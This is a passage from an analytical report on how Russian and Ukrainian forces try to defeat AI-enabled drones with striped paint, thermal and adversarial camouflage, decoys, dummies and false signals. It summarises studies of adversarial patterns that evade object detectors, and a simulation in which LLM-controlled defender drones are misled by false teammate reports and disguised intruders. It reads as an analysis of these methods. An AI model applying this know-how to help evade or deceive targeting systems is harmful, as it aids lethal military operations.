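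The Hornet usually follows a road, flying no higher than 200 metres. One daytime camera faces forward and another faces down. The software identifies objects and labels each by type on the operator's screen, and the operator decides which to attack. The drone can lock on from an average of 300 to 500 metres and then dives without further help. The dive sometimes fails. Shumlianskyi mentions misses in which the automatic system did not allow for small obstacles. Russian reports from early spring 2026 describe trials of a forward-facing thermal camera.

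Shumlianskyi dates the Hornet's arrival to the spring of 2025, but RFE/RL dates it to the spring of 2026. In a June interview, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps gave a history that fits both dates (Altman, 2026, *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*). The corps had been receiving the basic model, with a range of 50 km, for almost a year. It started testing longer-range conversions in early winter and began using them in combat in January or February. The conversions now reach up to 250 km. Russian units near the front had probably known the drone for months before it appeared over the supply roads.

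The officer also said that the software can recognise and attack a target without an operator. But the corps' policy is that only the operator makes the decision. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian initiative that develops battlefield technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike.

Paint could still matter with a person in charge, because one operator may be supervising several Hornets and may be looking at another screen when a truck that triggers no prompt goes by. At its cruising speed of 100 to 120 km/h, a Hornet reaches a parked truck 500 metres ahead in 15 to 18 seconds, which leaves the operator little time to notice it unaided.

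### Stripes and swirls

The first widely reported photograph showed a KamAZ truck in black and white stripes. Khomenko, in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, credits it to a 30 May report by Defense Express. More pictures followed within days. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, describes two patterns on KamAZ and Ural heavy trucks: broadly straight zebra stripes and swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres.

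RFE/RL treated the swirls as a possible sign that the patterns were already evolving. But Newdick's article, dated 1 June, shows both patterns. Two days is too short for Ukrainian developers to retrain a model and for Russian crews to notice, so different units were more likely trying out different ideas.

The paint resembles the "dazzle" camouflage that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917. His patterns left a ship visible but made it harder for a submarine crew to judge the distance and heading they needed to aim a torpedo. Defense Express pointed out that recognition software does not rely on those measurements, so any success dazzle paint had at sea is no evidence that it works on trucks.

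Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the stripes may work better than many people expect. He told RFE/RL that they push the trucks "out of distribution", a deliberate form of the distribution shift described earlier. He also said that any particular paint job would work only for a short time. Developers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, but the crews could then change the paint and make them retrain it again. On this view, the crews have the advantage because a few tins of paint are cheaper than a new set of training images.

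Ukrainian officers were dismissive of the paint. United24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a drone regiment, as saying, "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos". The Azov officer told Altman on 9 June that Russia had no effective way to protect its supply traffic yet, but might find one within a month or so. Even one of the Russian bloggers who reported the paint doubted that it would affect modern algorithms.

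None of these people gave a number for the paint's effect, and no public account compares how often Hornets find or hit striped trucks with how often they find or hit plain ones. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) includes a later comment by Humphreys, from July, which is again about what a model "may not realize".

Neither army can easily make the measurement alone. Ukrainian crews know which striped trucks they attacked, but not how many passed under a drone without triggering a prompt. A Russian driver who arrives safely doesn't know whether a drone flew over. Strike videos are a poor substitute, since they show only trucks that somebody noticed.

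### Other ways to stop a Hornet

Besides paint, Russian forces used anti-drone nets far behind the front and people with shotguns every 50 metres along critical roads, according to the Azov officer. The officer estimated that electronic warfare made up only about a tenth of the effort against drones.

A Russian claim from later in June gave electronic warfare a larger role. Komolov (2026), in the state newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, relayed an interview with a howitzer battalion commander with the call sign Porog. Porog conceded that Hornets are hard to fight, but said that radar detects them, electronic warfare suppresses them, and his side had now found ways to deal with them. He gave no figures, and he was talking about protecting guns, which stay in one area, rather than trucks on a long road.

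Porog's claim is plausible for some Hornets. Shumlianskyi describes a drone that can follow its route without satellite navigation or a constant radio link, so jamming should have little effect on its flight. But if Ukrainian policy requires an operator to approve each target, the drone still needs a working link until it locks onto the target. Jamming that link would also give Ukraine a reason to let the software approve targets instead.

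### Thermal cameras

Paint changes what an ordinary camera records, but many commentators replied that it would not affect a thermal camera. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher on military technology, made this point in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article, and Defense Express made it too.

The physics supports them. A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces radiate. Each square metre of a surface radiates a power of *εσT*⁴, where *T* is the absolute temperature, *σ* is a constant, and *ε* is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the material. Ordinary black and white paints have almost the same emissivity at the wavelengths most thermal cameras use. The stripes therefore nearly vanish from the image when they are at the same temperature, while the engine stays bright. In strong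 sun, the black stripes warm up more than the white ones and may show faintly.

This reply applies only to drones with a thermal camera. According to Shumlianskyi, Hornets mostly carry daytime cameras, and the thermal camera is still experimental. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute said in the France 24 article that crews might also combine the paint with thermal camouflage.

Thermal detectors are trained models too, and an opponent can try to fool them by changing a surface's emissivity instead of its colour. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with panels on people. In physical tests at several distances and angles, a fixed pattern defeated the detector in about 77 percent of cases on average. An electrically switchable panel of 24 cells, which can change its pattern to suit the background, did so in up to 92 percent. Hiding a person differs from hiding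 a truck with a hot engine, so these figures do not predict what would happen on a supply road, but they make it unsafe to assume that adding a thermal camera solves the problem permanently.

### Tyres on bombers

Russia had tried to change how valuable equipment looked well before the striped trucks. In August 2023, nearly two years before Operation Spiderweb, ground crews began laying old tyres on the wings and fuselages of parked bombers. A satellite photograph of 28 August shows them on a Tu-95MS at Engels air base. The tyres baffled observers at first, but *The War Zone*, the publication Newdick writes for, suggested that they were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare their camera's view with a stored picture of the target.

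Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave a similar explanation in September 2024. She called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" of a problem with AI models. She said a model looks for the shape of a plane from above, and "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" when there are tyres on the wings. She also warned, much as Humphreys did about paint, that programmers could spend far too long on such a case and gain very little once a new pattern appeared.

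Her remarks are good evidence that tyres can disturb trained models. They don't show that tyres made any missile miss a bomber, and it isn't certain that the missiles used a trained model. A seeker that only compares its view with a stored picture would also find a worse match if the wings had changed since someone took the picture. Fixing that would take a newer picture rather than thousands of labelled images.

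### Foliage and nets in the laboratory

Laboratory studies provide measurements that reports from the front lack, but their conditions differ from those at the front in several ways. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, September 2026) reports tests on real photographs of military vehicles. The team, mostly from the Dutch research organisation TNO, further trained a general-purpose detector on 360 photographs of uncovered vehicles, 24 for each of 15 classes, such as the Leopard 2 tank and the PzH 2000 howitzer.

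The test used 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles from the web, covering only seven of the 15 classes. The vehicles are under foliage, nets or multispectral camouflage, a material designed to hide them from other sensors as well as ordinary cameras.

Stein and colleagues scored the detector by mean average precision. To calculate average precision for one class, a tester ranks the detector's boxes by confidence, goes down the list, and at each correct box records the share of boxes so far that are correct. Suppose there are three tanks, and the detector draws three boxes that are, in order, right, wrong and right. The shares are 1/1 and 2/3, the missed tank counts as 0, and the average is about 0.56. They then averaged over the classes and over ten thresholds for how closely a box must fit the vehicle. A score of 56 therefore does not mean that the detector found 56 percent of the vehicles.

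| Images used for training | No cover | Any cover | Foliage | Netting | Multispectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered vehicles only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars drawn on some images | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With artificial camouflage on some images | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |

Camouflage lowered the detector's score by about 30 points. Foliage and nets had the largest effect, which the team attributes to their breaking up a vehicle's silhouette. Multispectral camouflage, which mostly changes the surface and leaves the shape intact, had a small effect. This result doesn't show how well it works against the thermal sensors it is also meant for.

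For the lower rows, Stein and colleagues trained the detector without any real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. They used an image-editing model to draw camouflage onto the original 360 pictures, which gave 1,080 artificial ones. A training mix with a quarter of these recovered 13 of the 30 lost points without worsening results on uncovered vehicles. Even black bars helped, so part of the gain comes from training on vehicles with pieces missing. Developers could do the same with zebra stripes soon after the first photograph appears, so the thousands of images that Humphreys estimates a repair needs do not have to be photographs.

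But the repair was incomplete, and it failed on multispectral camouflage, which the editing model drew badly. After the team adjusted the editing model on 14 pairs of pictures, the multispectral score rose to 76.5. A mix with half artificial images raised it further to 79.8 but lowered the overall score. The multispectral scores come from only 69 test photographs and four vehicle classes, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

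Stein and colleagues also knew which kinds of cover the test would contain and prompted the editing model to draw them, but a Russian crew can use a different kind.

For a drone over a road, the drop could be larger or smaller than 30 points. In close-up photographs taken from the ground, the vehicles generally remain easy to see, and the hard part is telling one type from another. Six of the seven classes have similar features, such as turrets, barrels and tracks. A Hornet has an easier task if it only has to separate trucks from their surroundings, and the box it draws around a truck doesn't need to fit tightly. But its camera points down from a moving aircraft, often from hundreds of metres away, and the vehicle fills far less of the picture.

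A drone also takes many pictures of the same truck. If a detector had a 10 percent chance of finding the truck in each frame, and the frames were independent, it would have an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding it at least once in 20 frames. But the same paint is in every frame and may cause the same failure each time, so the frames aren't independent. The true figure is between 10 and 88 percent, and a test on single photographs can't show where in that range it falls.

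### Patterns made for a particular detector

Newdick calls the Russian paint "extemporized", and no report suggests that anyone calculated the stripes. Researchers, by contrast, have used computers to search for patterns that lower a chosen detector's score. These optimised patterns often produce dramatic results, but the results are a poor guide to what improvised paint can do.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a study from Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, separates the two effects. The researchers covered the clothes of computer-rendered people with random and optimised angular camouflage patterns in five sets of colours. In the most successful set, average precision was 0.70 with the random patterns and 0.26 with the optimised ones. The colours and general style were the same, so only the arrangement of the shapes can explain the difference. The Russian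 stripes are closer to the random patterns.

The optimised patterns also lost most of their effect when the researchers kept the shapes but used another set of colours. They did no physical tests, and mud, dust and fading would change the colours on a truck within weeks. In a simpler version of the experiment, they placed a patch on people in ordinary photographs, which lowered the score only from 0.45 to 0.39 at best.

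Whether the designer knows the opponent's detector also matters. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) optimised clothing patterns against one detector and then tested them digitally on seven others. Patterns made for the detector Faster R-CNN evaded it in 93 percent of cases and the others in 40 to 96 percent. Patterns made for YOLOv8 evaded it in 67 percent and the others in 14 to 79 percent. A Russian workshop that did not know which model a Hornet runs could not predict where in such a range its pattern would fall, though it might learn more by recovering an intact Hornet.

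Those two studies concern people, while *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) deals with vehicles. Its patterns blend in with the surroundings, so a human observer is also less likely to notice them, which would remove the main drawback of the zebra stripes. The researchers report that the patterns lower the scores of detectors they were not designed for, and that they carry over to the physical world. But the method works on flat images and does not model the vehicle's three-dimensional shape, its materials or changes in viewpoint, all of which matter when a drone circles a truck.

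### What retraining can cost

Newdick suggests that the stripes could backfire. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so developers could train a drone to look for the pattern and treat any truck with it as hostile. After a model has been trained on enough examples, the stripes are easier to recognise than a green truck under trees.

Marijan warned that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern may also flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. De Cubber described the same problem for developers, who don't want a detector trained on military buses to generalise to school buses.

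To make a model better at finding trucks under any paint, developers have to reduce the weight it gives to colour, which makes it worse at telling whose trucks they are. Green paint and the "Z" that Russian forces put on their vehicles are among the few visible differences between an army KamAZ and a civilian one, and many civilian firms drive KamAZ trucks.

The roads where Hornets look for targets carry both military and civilian traffic, RFE/RL notes, so a small rise in the error rate can have a large effect. Suppose that 50 military and 1,000 civilian trucks use a road in a day. A detector that flags 80 percent of the military trucks and 1 percent of the civilian ones produces 40 correct prompts and 10 false ones. After retraining, it flags 90 percent of the military trucks, including striped ones, but also 3 percent of the civilian ones, which produces 45 correct prompts and 30 false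 ones. The share of prompts that point to a civilian truck rises from 20 to 40 percent. These numbers are invented, and no public source gives real ones for the Hornet.

A test that counted only military trucks would show this retraining as an improvement, from 80 to 90 percent. Whether the 30 false prompts lead to false engagements depends on the operator, who has to recognise a civilian truck on a video screen in the seconds before the drone reaches it, possibly while watching other drones.

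## Decoys and false signals

Decoys are objects or signals that imitate real targets or threats. Unlike the stripes on a truck, which are meant to hide it from a drone's software, decoys are meant to make the enemy detect something that isn't there. Both armies in Ukraine send decoys along with their attacking drones and set up dummy equipment on the ground.

A decoy can succeed in two ways. The opponent may mistake it for a real target and shoot at it, or may recognise it as a fake only after spending time, attention or computing power that a real target then doesn't get. The second way works even if the opponent never misidentifies a target. Suppose five armed drones and fifteen decoys cross a district together, and the local crew can always identify a drone after a close look but has time for only five looks. If the crew picks at random, it will examine 1.25 armed drones on average, instead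 of the five it would have examined without the decoys.

### What a radar crew sees

Russia's main decoy drones are the Gerbera, a cheap foam relative of the Shahed, and the wooden Parodiya. The Associated Press's November 2024 investigation *Operation False Target* traces the plan behind them to late 2022. A person familiar with Russian drone production said the idea was to leave defenders in "complete uncertainty" about whether a drone was a weapon or a toy.

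*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) reports that both drones carry a Luneburg lens. The lens is a ball whose material bends radio waves most strongly near the centre, which focuses a radar's waves on the far side. A metal layer there reflects them straight back to the radar, whereas a plain metal ball scatters them in all directions. Engineers measure the strength of an echo as a radar cross-section, in square metres. For a metal ball of radius *R* it is π*R*², and for a perfect Luneburg reflector it is 4π³*R*⁴/λ², where λ is the wavelength. With a radius of 10 cm and a wavelength of 3 cm, the ball has a cross-section of 0.03 square metres and the reflector about 14. A foam drone with this reflector can therefore produce as strong an echo as a much larger aircraft.

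Colonel Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, told the Associated Press that for his side each drone is "just a point on the radar", with a speed, a direction and an altitude. If a classifier has only that information, it cannot tell a decoy from a Shahed that flies the same way, however well it is trained, because the sensor doesn't record the difference. A closer look may not help either. A Ukrainian sharpshooter said that crews learn what a drone contains only after shooting it down.

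A decoy with a strong radar echo can still fail. In early 2023 Russia hung radar reflectors from balloons, apparently with little success, according to Covert Shores' *Deceptively Simple*. A balloon drifts with the wind, so its speed may have given it away.

Decoys also strain the defence as a whole. In Gwara Media's *Russia shifts to massive waves of drone strikes*, a Ukrainian air defence commander says that radars can show three or four drones flying together as a single target. Some decoys carry a live camera, which helps Russia locate the crews that fire at them.

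### Share of the raids and cost

Estimates vary for the share of the drones that are decoys. In November 2024 the Associated Press' source and Serhii Beskrestnov both put it at more than half. Ihnat described an even split in February 2025 (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*) and on another occasion gave 40 percent (Ukrinform, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*). None of these accounts includes a counting method.

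The production figures don't match the estimates well. The Associated Press' source said the factory at Alabuga built about 40 unarmed and 10 armed drones a day. If Russia had launched all of these and no others, 80 percent would have been decoys. Russia may also have launched armed drones from stock, or the source may have described an unusual period.

The effect on the raids is just as hard to measure. The Ukrainian broadcaster Espreso reports that 3.18 percent of Russian drones, decoys included, reached their targets in August 2024, and 4.83 percent in October, when Russia used more decoys. Espreso considers this a modest result for Russia, but counting decoys understates the success rate of the armed drones, because a decoy without a warhead usually has nothing to hit. If half of October's drones were decoys that hit nothing, 9.7 percent of the armed ones got through. That is triple the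 August rate if Russia used no decoys in August, and a smaller increase if it used some. Russia also launched 80 percent more drones in October than in August by the Associated Press' count, and the larger number could have overloaded the defences even without any deception.

Maurin puts the price of a decoy below $10,000. The Associated Press' source put an armed Shahed at about $50,000, so Russia can send at least five decoys for the price of one Shahed. A Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars, far more than any decoy it might be fired at. But Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500. If a decoy costs the full $10,000 and crews need fewer than four Stings to bring it down, Ukraine spends less than Russia, leaving aside radars and wages. Cheap interceptors therefore remove much of the financial advantage of decoys, though they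 don't give crews more time.

Russia has kept using decoys. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia uses Parodiya decoy drones again during attack on Kyiv Oblast* (2026) describes dozens of Parodiyas circling to distract air defences on 2 May, after a pause of several months. A raid of 433 drones on the night before 1 November included Gerberas and Parodiyas (NV, *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered*, 2026).

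### Ukraine's decoy drones

Decoys often cost almost as much as the real weapon, according to Covert Shores. An army might then do better to buy more weapons. Ukraine seems to have avoided this problem. One of its decoys has a plastic pipe for a fuselage, a small electric motor in the nose and a radar reflector inside. In 2025 a Ukrainian long-range strike drone cost about $200,000 and some decoys only a few thousand, according to an article for CEPA, a policy institute in Washington. A commander with the call sign Casper said that decoys go first to open a corridor across the front line, where Russian air defence is densest.

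In *Russians discover Ukraine uses decoy drones, just like them*, two Ukrainian military sources told Euromaidan Press that strike drones fly past while Russian crews reload after firing at decoys. The tactic depends on a crew firing at the decoy, and it still works if the crew realises its mistake a minute later. Neither account includes an estimate of how many more strike drones get through because of the decoys.

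### What a classifier is worth against decoys

Suppose a defender has a better sensor than Ihnat's radar, such as a camera on an interceptor drone, and a model trained to flag armed drones. In a raid of 100 armed drones and 100 decoys, the model flags 90 percent of the armed drones and 20 percent of the decoys, so 90 of the 110 flagged objects, or 82 percent, are armed. If the defender sends one interceptor at each flagged object, it uses 110 interceptors to engage 90 armed drones, or 1.22 per armed drone engaged.

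The opponent can now build better decoys and send three with every armed drone. The model flags these decoys 80 percent of the time.

| Raid of 200 objects | Armed drones flagged | Decoys flagged | Chance that a flagged object is armed | Interceptors per armed drone engaged | Interceptors per armed drone without a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 armed drones, 100 crude decoys | 90 | 20 | 82% | 1.22 | 2 |
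| 100 armed drones, 100 better decoys | 90 | 80 | 53% | 1.89 | 2 |
| 50 armed drones, 150 better decoys | 45 | 120 | 27% | 3.67 | 4 |

The last column is for a defender who engages everything. Against the better decoys, the classifier hardly improves on that.

The number of interceptors per armed drone engaged is 1 + *d* × *f*/*t*, where *d* is the number of decoys per armed drone, *f* is the share of decoys the model flags, and *t* is the share of armed drones it flags. The opponent can raise *d* by building more decoys and *f* by building better ones, and the two effects multiply. The share of armed drones flagged stays at 90 percent throughout, so a developer who tracked only that figure would see no change.

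The classifier also misses some armed drones, and the defender does not shoot at those. In the first row, it saves 90 interceptors and lets ten armed drones pass, which is nine interceptors saved for each armed drone missed. In the second row, it saves only three for each. If interceptors cost $2,500, three are worth $7,500, and the 50 kg of explosives that a Shahed usually carries can easily do more damage than that, so the defender would do better to shoot at everything. With missiles at a million dollars each, the saving would be $3 million, and the choice would depend on what the drone was likely to hit.

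These figures assume that every interceptor hits. If only half do and the crews keep trying, the numbers in the last two columns double.

*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) uses error rates of this kind in a simulation where software chooses which drones to intercept. The simulated sensor correctly labels 70 percent of the drones that carry powerful explosives, but gives the same label to 10 percent of those that carry weak ones. If there were equal numbers of the two types and no others, 88 percent of the drones with that label would carry powerful explosives. The error rates are fixed in the simulation, so the attacker cannot make its weak drones look more dangerous.

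Some real decoys don't fit the example because they are armed. Ihnat has said that Gerberas can carry explosives. *Built as a cheap Shahed lookalike, Russia's Gerbera now flies* (Zoria, 2026) reports on photographs from a Ukrainian Telegram channel that show a larger version, the Gerbera-2, with a 10 kg warhead and a separate bag of incendiary mixture. A model that labels this drone "Gerbera" is correct, but the defender can no longer conclude from the label that the drone is safe to ignore.

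Russia has also mounted fake weapons on real drones. The first Shahed carrying a real R-60 air-to-air missile appeared in late 2025, and by March 2026 Russia was fitting mock-ups of the missile to other Shaheds (Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*). Beskrestnov said the aim was to intimidate Ukrainian pilots and attract interceptor crews, who would all want to destroy such an important target. The Shahed itself is usually a real threat, so defenders who are fooled misjudge which threat to deal with first. In June, Colonel Oleksandr Zaruba, a Ukrainian military analyst, confirmed to Ukrinform that the Geran-2 had carried both real and imitation missiles.

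### Dummies on the ground

On the ground, a dummy usually has to fool a person watching drone video. Ukraine protects its Patriot air defence batteries with dummies made of painted wood, metal and parts from broken equipment. Two American air defence officers explain in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that these dummies only have to look real from a reconnaissance drone at altitude. Both Ukraine and Russia now use cheap reconnaissance drones because they lose so many, and the video is often poor. A team stays near the dummy, moves its parts around and tends to it after a strike, which helps convince Russian analysts that they hit a real battery.

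As evidence that the dummies work, the officers compare Russian claims with deliveries to Ukraine. Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and up to five more later that year, but Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using them. Many of the claims were therefore false, but the comparison doesn't show how many came from mistaking dummies for real systems, because officials may also have exaggerated or counted a single launcher or radar as a "system". The officers also argue that the US Army should adopt such dummies.

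In January 2026 a drone from Rubicon, an elite Russian unit, hit a dummy F-16 on an airfield near Kropyvnytskyi, 200 km behind the front. The dummy's drooping wings and wrongly shaped air intake were visible in the drone's own video (Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16*), and Rubicon later conceded that the aircraft was a fake. A pilot flew the drone by live video, so the case shows at most that the decoy fooled a person. The pilot might have noticed the wings in the last seconds and struck anyway, since a one-way drone has few other uses by that point.

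Dummies can also draw attention away from nearby equipment. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, published on 2 December 2026, relays two cases from Ukraine's 42nd Brigade. In one, Russian troops left a dummy launcher in plain view near their real firing positions. In the other, they disguised a wrecked tank as the one that had just fired, while the working tank stood in a better-hidden shelter nearby. Ukrainian drone crews looking for the source of incoming fire may stop searching at the first plausible object. The brigade noticed both tricks but can't know how many others it has missed.

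Kosovo in 1999 is one of the few cases in which somebody later checked the damage on the ground. NATO pilots believed they had destroyed more than 120 Serbian tanks, and gun-camera footage seemed to confirm it. Months later, a NATO team confirmed 93 tanks hit, 26 of them completely destroyed, according to Just Security. Just Security lists decoys among the reasons for the gap, along with movement at night and the pilots' altitude. Decoys can't explain most of the gap, though, because 67 of the tanks were real and had been hit but not completely destroyed.

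### The Middle East in 2025 and 2026

No such count is available for the American-led air campaign against Iran in spring 2026. The Pentagon claimed to have struck more than 11,000 targets in five weeks. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes* summarises a New York Times report of American intelligence assessments that Iran had used decoys and underground sites to preserve many of its missile launchers. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, relayed reports that some of the destroyed launchers were probably decoys. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither gives the number of decoys hit.

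Some of the best-known Iranian decoys never existed. Images that spread online appeared to be satellite photos of aircraft painted on the ground to attract bombs, but Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral "Satellite" Images* found SynthID watermarks in them, which mark images made by AI. Social media users also speculated that an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter shown being hit in Israel's video of 4 March was a decoy. SeeCheck's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* reports that no official source has confirmed that claim.

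The American decoys are better documented. In June 2025, when the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, a group of B-2 bombers flew west toward Guam, which experts saw as possible preparation for a strike. The seven bombers that carried out the attack flew east and stayed undetected for 18 hours (The Fiji Times' *US bombing of Iran started with a fake-out* (2025)). Fighters then flew ahead of them as decoys to draw out Iranian aircraft and missiles. In September 2026, wreckage gave the clearest evidence yet that American forces were using the ADM-160, a small air-launched decoy, over Iran. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) connects this use with the need to keep watching Iran's damaged air defences. A crew that switches on its radar to follow such a decoy reveals the radar's location. None of these reports mentions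 a trained model that mistook a decoy for a target.

### False radio traffic

Some decoys, such as a Luneburg lens, return a false radar echo. Others transmit signals of their own, such as the radio traffic of a unit that is somewhere else. Satellite spoofing is related, but it makes a receiver miscalculate its own position.

Maurin describes being in a command post at Pokrovsk on the night of 5 January 2025. Ukrainian soldiers were due to occupy a trench at Kotlyne the next day, and nobody in the command post knew whether Russian troops already held it. Maurin knew the Russians were listening, so he radioed for help, pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two people leaving a bunker with a third, unarmed person, apparently a prisoner, and starting to check the trench. The call had revealed who held the trench. This is one participant's account,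 and the link between the call and the search is inferred from the timing, although two minutes leaves little room for coincidence.

The listeners who reacted to the call were human. Maurin wants armies to use such deception against automated systems too, and has founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys that imitate the signals of military units. The company would benefit if armies agreed, but he writes that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". He also expects a system trained on confirmed fakes to recognise the same fake signal if it reappears, so a signal decoy may work best the first time.

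A decoy's signals also have to match the real unit's habits. The American officers write that Ukrainian Patriot units transmit as little as possible, so a wooden Patriot that never transmits doesn't look suspicious. A unit whose radar ran on a regular schedule would need decoys that transmitted too.

Software can also receive false information from its own side. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) simulates four drones defending an area against two or four intruders, with large language models choosing what each drone does. In some runs, one of the defenders reports false positions to the others. When a single model commanded the whole team, these reports raised the breach rate, the share of runs in which an intruder got through, by 12 percentage points. When the defenders divided the work by bidding for tasks, the rate changed by no more than 5 points.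 Under false reports, the breach rate was 30 points lower with a more capable model in command than with a cheap one. The intruders don't adapt to the defenders' system between runs, so these results cover only one fixed kind of false report.

### Evidence that a decoy has fooled a trained model

In November 2026 the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that Russian troops were setting up false firing positions with mannequins to distract Ukrainian drones that use machine vision. This is the clearest report of an army using ground decoys against trained models, but UNN did not say whether they worked. Even if a drone hit a mannequin, an outsider could not tell if the decoy had fooled the software without knowing whether the software or the pilot had chosen the target.

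Ullah and colleagues tested, only in simulation, a disguise that does the opposite of a decoy by making a real threat look harmless. They gave the language models a picture of each object in the air so that the defenders could ignore birds and civilian drones. Then they replaced the pictures of the intruders with photographs of real drones built from stuffed birds, with mechanical parts still visible. The more capable model stopped pursuing the disguised intruders in 59 to 61 percent of its decisions, compared with 1 to 16 percent before, even though nobody had optimised the disguise against it.

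A one-sentence warning about disguised intruders reduced the figure to between 0 and 25 percent. Adding a warning is much faster than retraining a detector, but someone has to know about the disguise first. A defender warned about fake birds may also waste time on real ones. The experiment used clean reference photographs rather than frames from a moving camera, and general-purpose models with no training for the task. It shows that a crude disguise can deceive a trained model, but not how often one would deceive a detector on a drone in Ukraine.

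### Claims of automatic decoy rejection

Ukraine's defence ministry says the software on its longer-range drones can already tell real equipment from decoys by geometry, surface texture and heat, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. The ministry gave no test results, but the decoys now in use give some idea of how much each of these cues could help.

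Errors in its shape would expose the F-16 dummy near Kropyvnytskyi at close range, but not at a distance. The truck in the first section covers 40 pixels at a kilometre, so if it is 8 metres long, each pixel covers 20 cm, and a model can't measure anything much smaller. Some decoys have no errors of shape because they are real equipment, like the wrecked Russian tank. Ukraine also has F-16s that can't fly, which the United States supplied for training and which could also serve as decoys. They differ from working aircraft in details such as missing safety markings and the wrong type of antenna on the nose.

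Surface texture is also an unreliable way to spot decoys from a distance, and mud or a net can hide it altogether. An inflatable decoy might look too smooth up close, but one built from parts of broken equipment has the right texture in many places.

Heat is harder to fake, because a working engine warms the metal around it. But Hornets mostly carry daytime cameras, and software that rejects cold vehicles will also reject real ones that have been parked since the previous evening. The Chinese manufacturer Gauss advertises inflatable tanks and aircraft that it says imitate heat and radio emissions as well as appearance (Geekweek Interia's *Rosja kupuje w Chinach dmuchane czołgi i samoloty*, a Polish summary of a November 2026 report in The Telegraph). The advertisement mentions field tests but is no better supported than the ministry's statement.

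Combining the three checks should reject more decoys, but it also rejects more real vehicles. Suppose each check passes 30 percent of decoys and 90 percent of real vehicles, the checks fail independently, and the software attacks only what passes all three. It then attacks 2.7 percent of decoys (0.3³) and 73 percent of real vehicles (0.9³). But a good dummy maker improves shape, surface and heat together, so a decoy that passes one check is more likely to pass the others. The software then attacks more than 2.7 percent of decoys. The wrecked tank passes the shape and surface checks automatically, so only the heat check can reject it.

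To judge the ministry's claim, an outsider would need to know both percentages, for decoys and for real vehicles, the distance at which the ministry measured them, and whether the software had trained on the same decoys. Many small Ukrainian workshops build dummies, and some units make their own out of scrap, so two dummies of the same weapon can look quite different. If Russian units do the same, Ukrainian software will keep having to classify dummies that were not in any training data.

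## How quickly countermeasures reduce a system's effect

Countermeasures such as jammers, striped paint and dummy tanks take time to appear, and so do the fixes for them. Both delays affect how much of its service life a weapon spends working properly. The best-known estimates of how long countermeasures take to appear range from two weeks to three months, and they mostly concern radio links and satellite navigation.

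### One cycle from both sides

Suppose the drone from the first section starts attacking supply trucks on one stretch of road. The transport unit soon notices that it is losing more trucks, but it can't tell why from the losses alone. The drones may have better pilots, a new radio frequency or a trained model, and each calls for a different remedy. Comparing many attacks helps identify the cause. According to *Ukraine War Tactics In 2024* (Watling and Reynolds, 2025), both armies stream drone footage to battalion and brigade command posts, and Russia keeps its larger formations on the same sector while rotating the units beneath them. This lets Russian commanders get to know the terrain over time, and it probably helps them notice a new weapon too.

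Recovered wreckage helps an opponent narrow down which countermeasures might work. CSIS reports that an opponent can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encrypting the onboard software makes it much harder to reproduce. An opponent who recovered a working copy of the targeting model could test paint schemes against it on a computer. Without one, the opponent has to paint real trucks and see whether drones still target them.

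An opponent can guess the weakness of a radio link more easily than that of a camera, because the link gives off signals that can be recorded and studied and a camera does not. *Mass Precision Strike*, a study for RUSI by Bronk and Watling, estimates that the opponent has enough data to jam or spoof a new system across the whole front after six to twelve weeks. Near a specialised jamming system such as Russia's Shipovnik-Aero, the process typically takes about two weeks.

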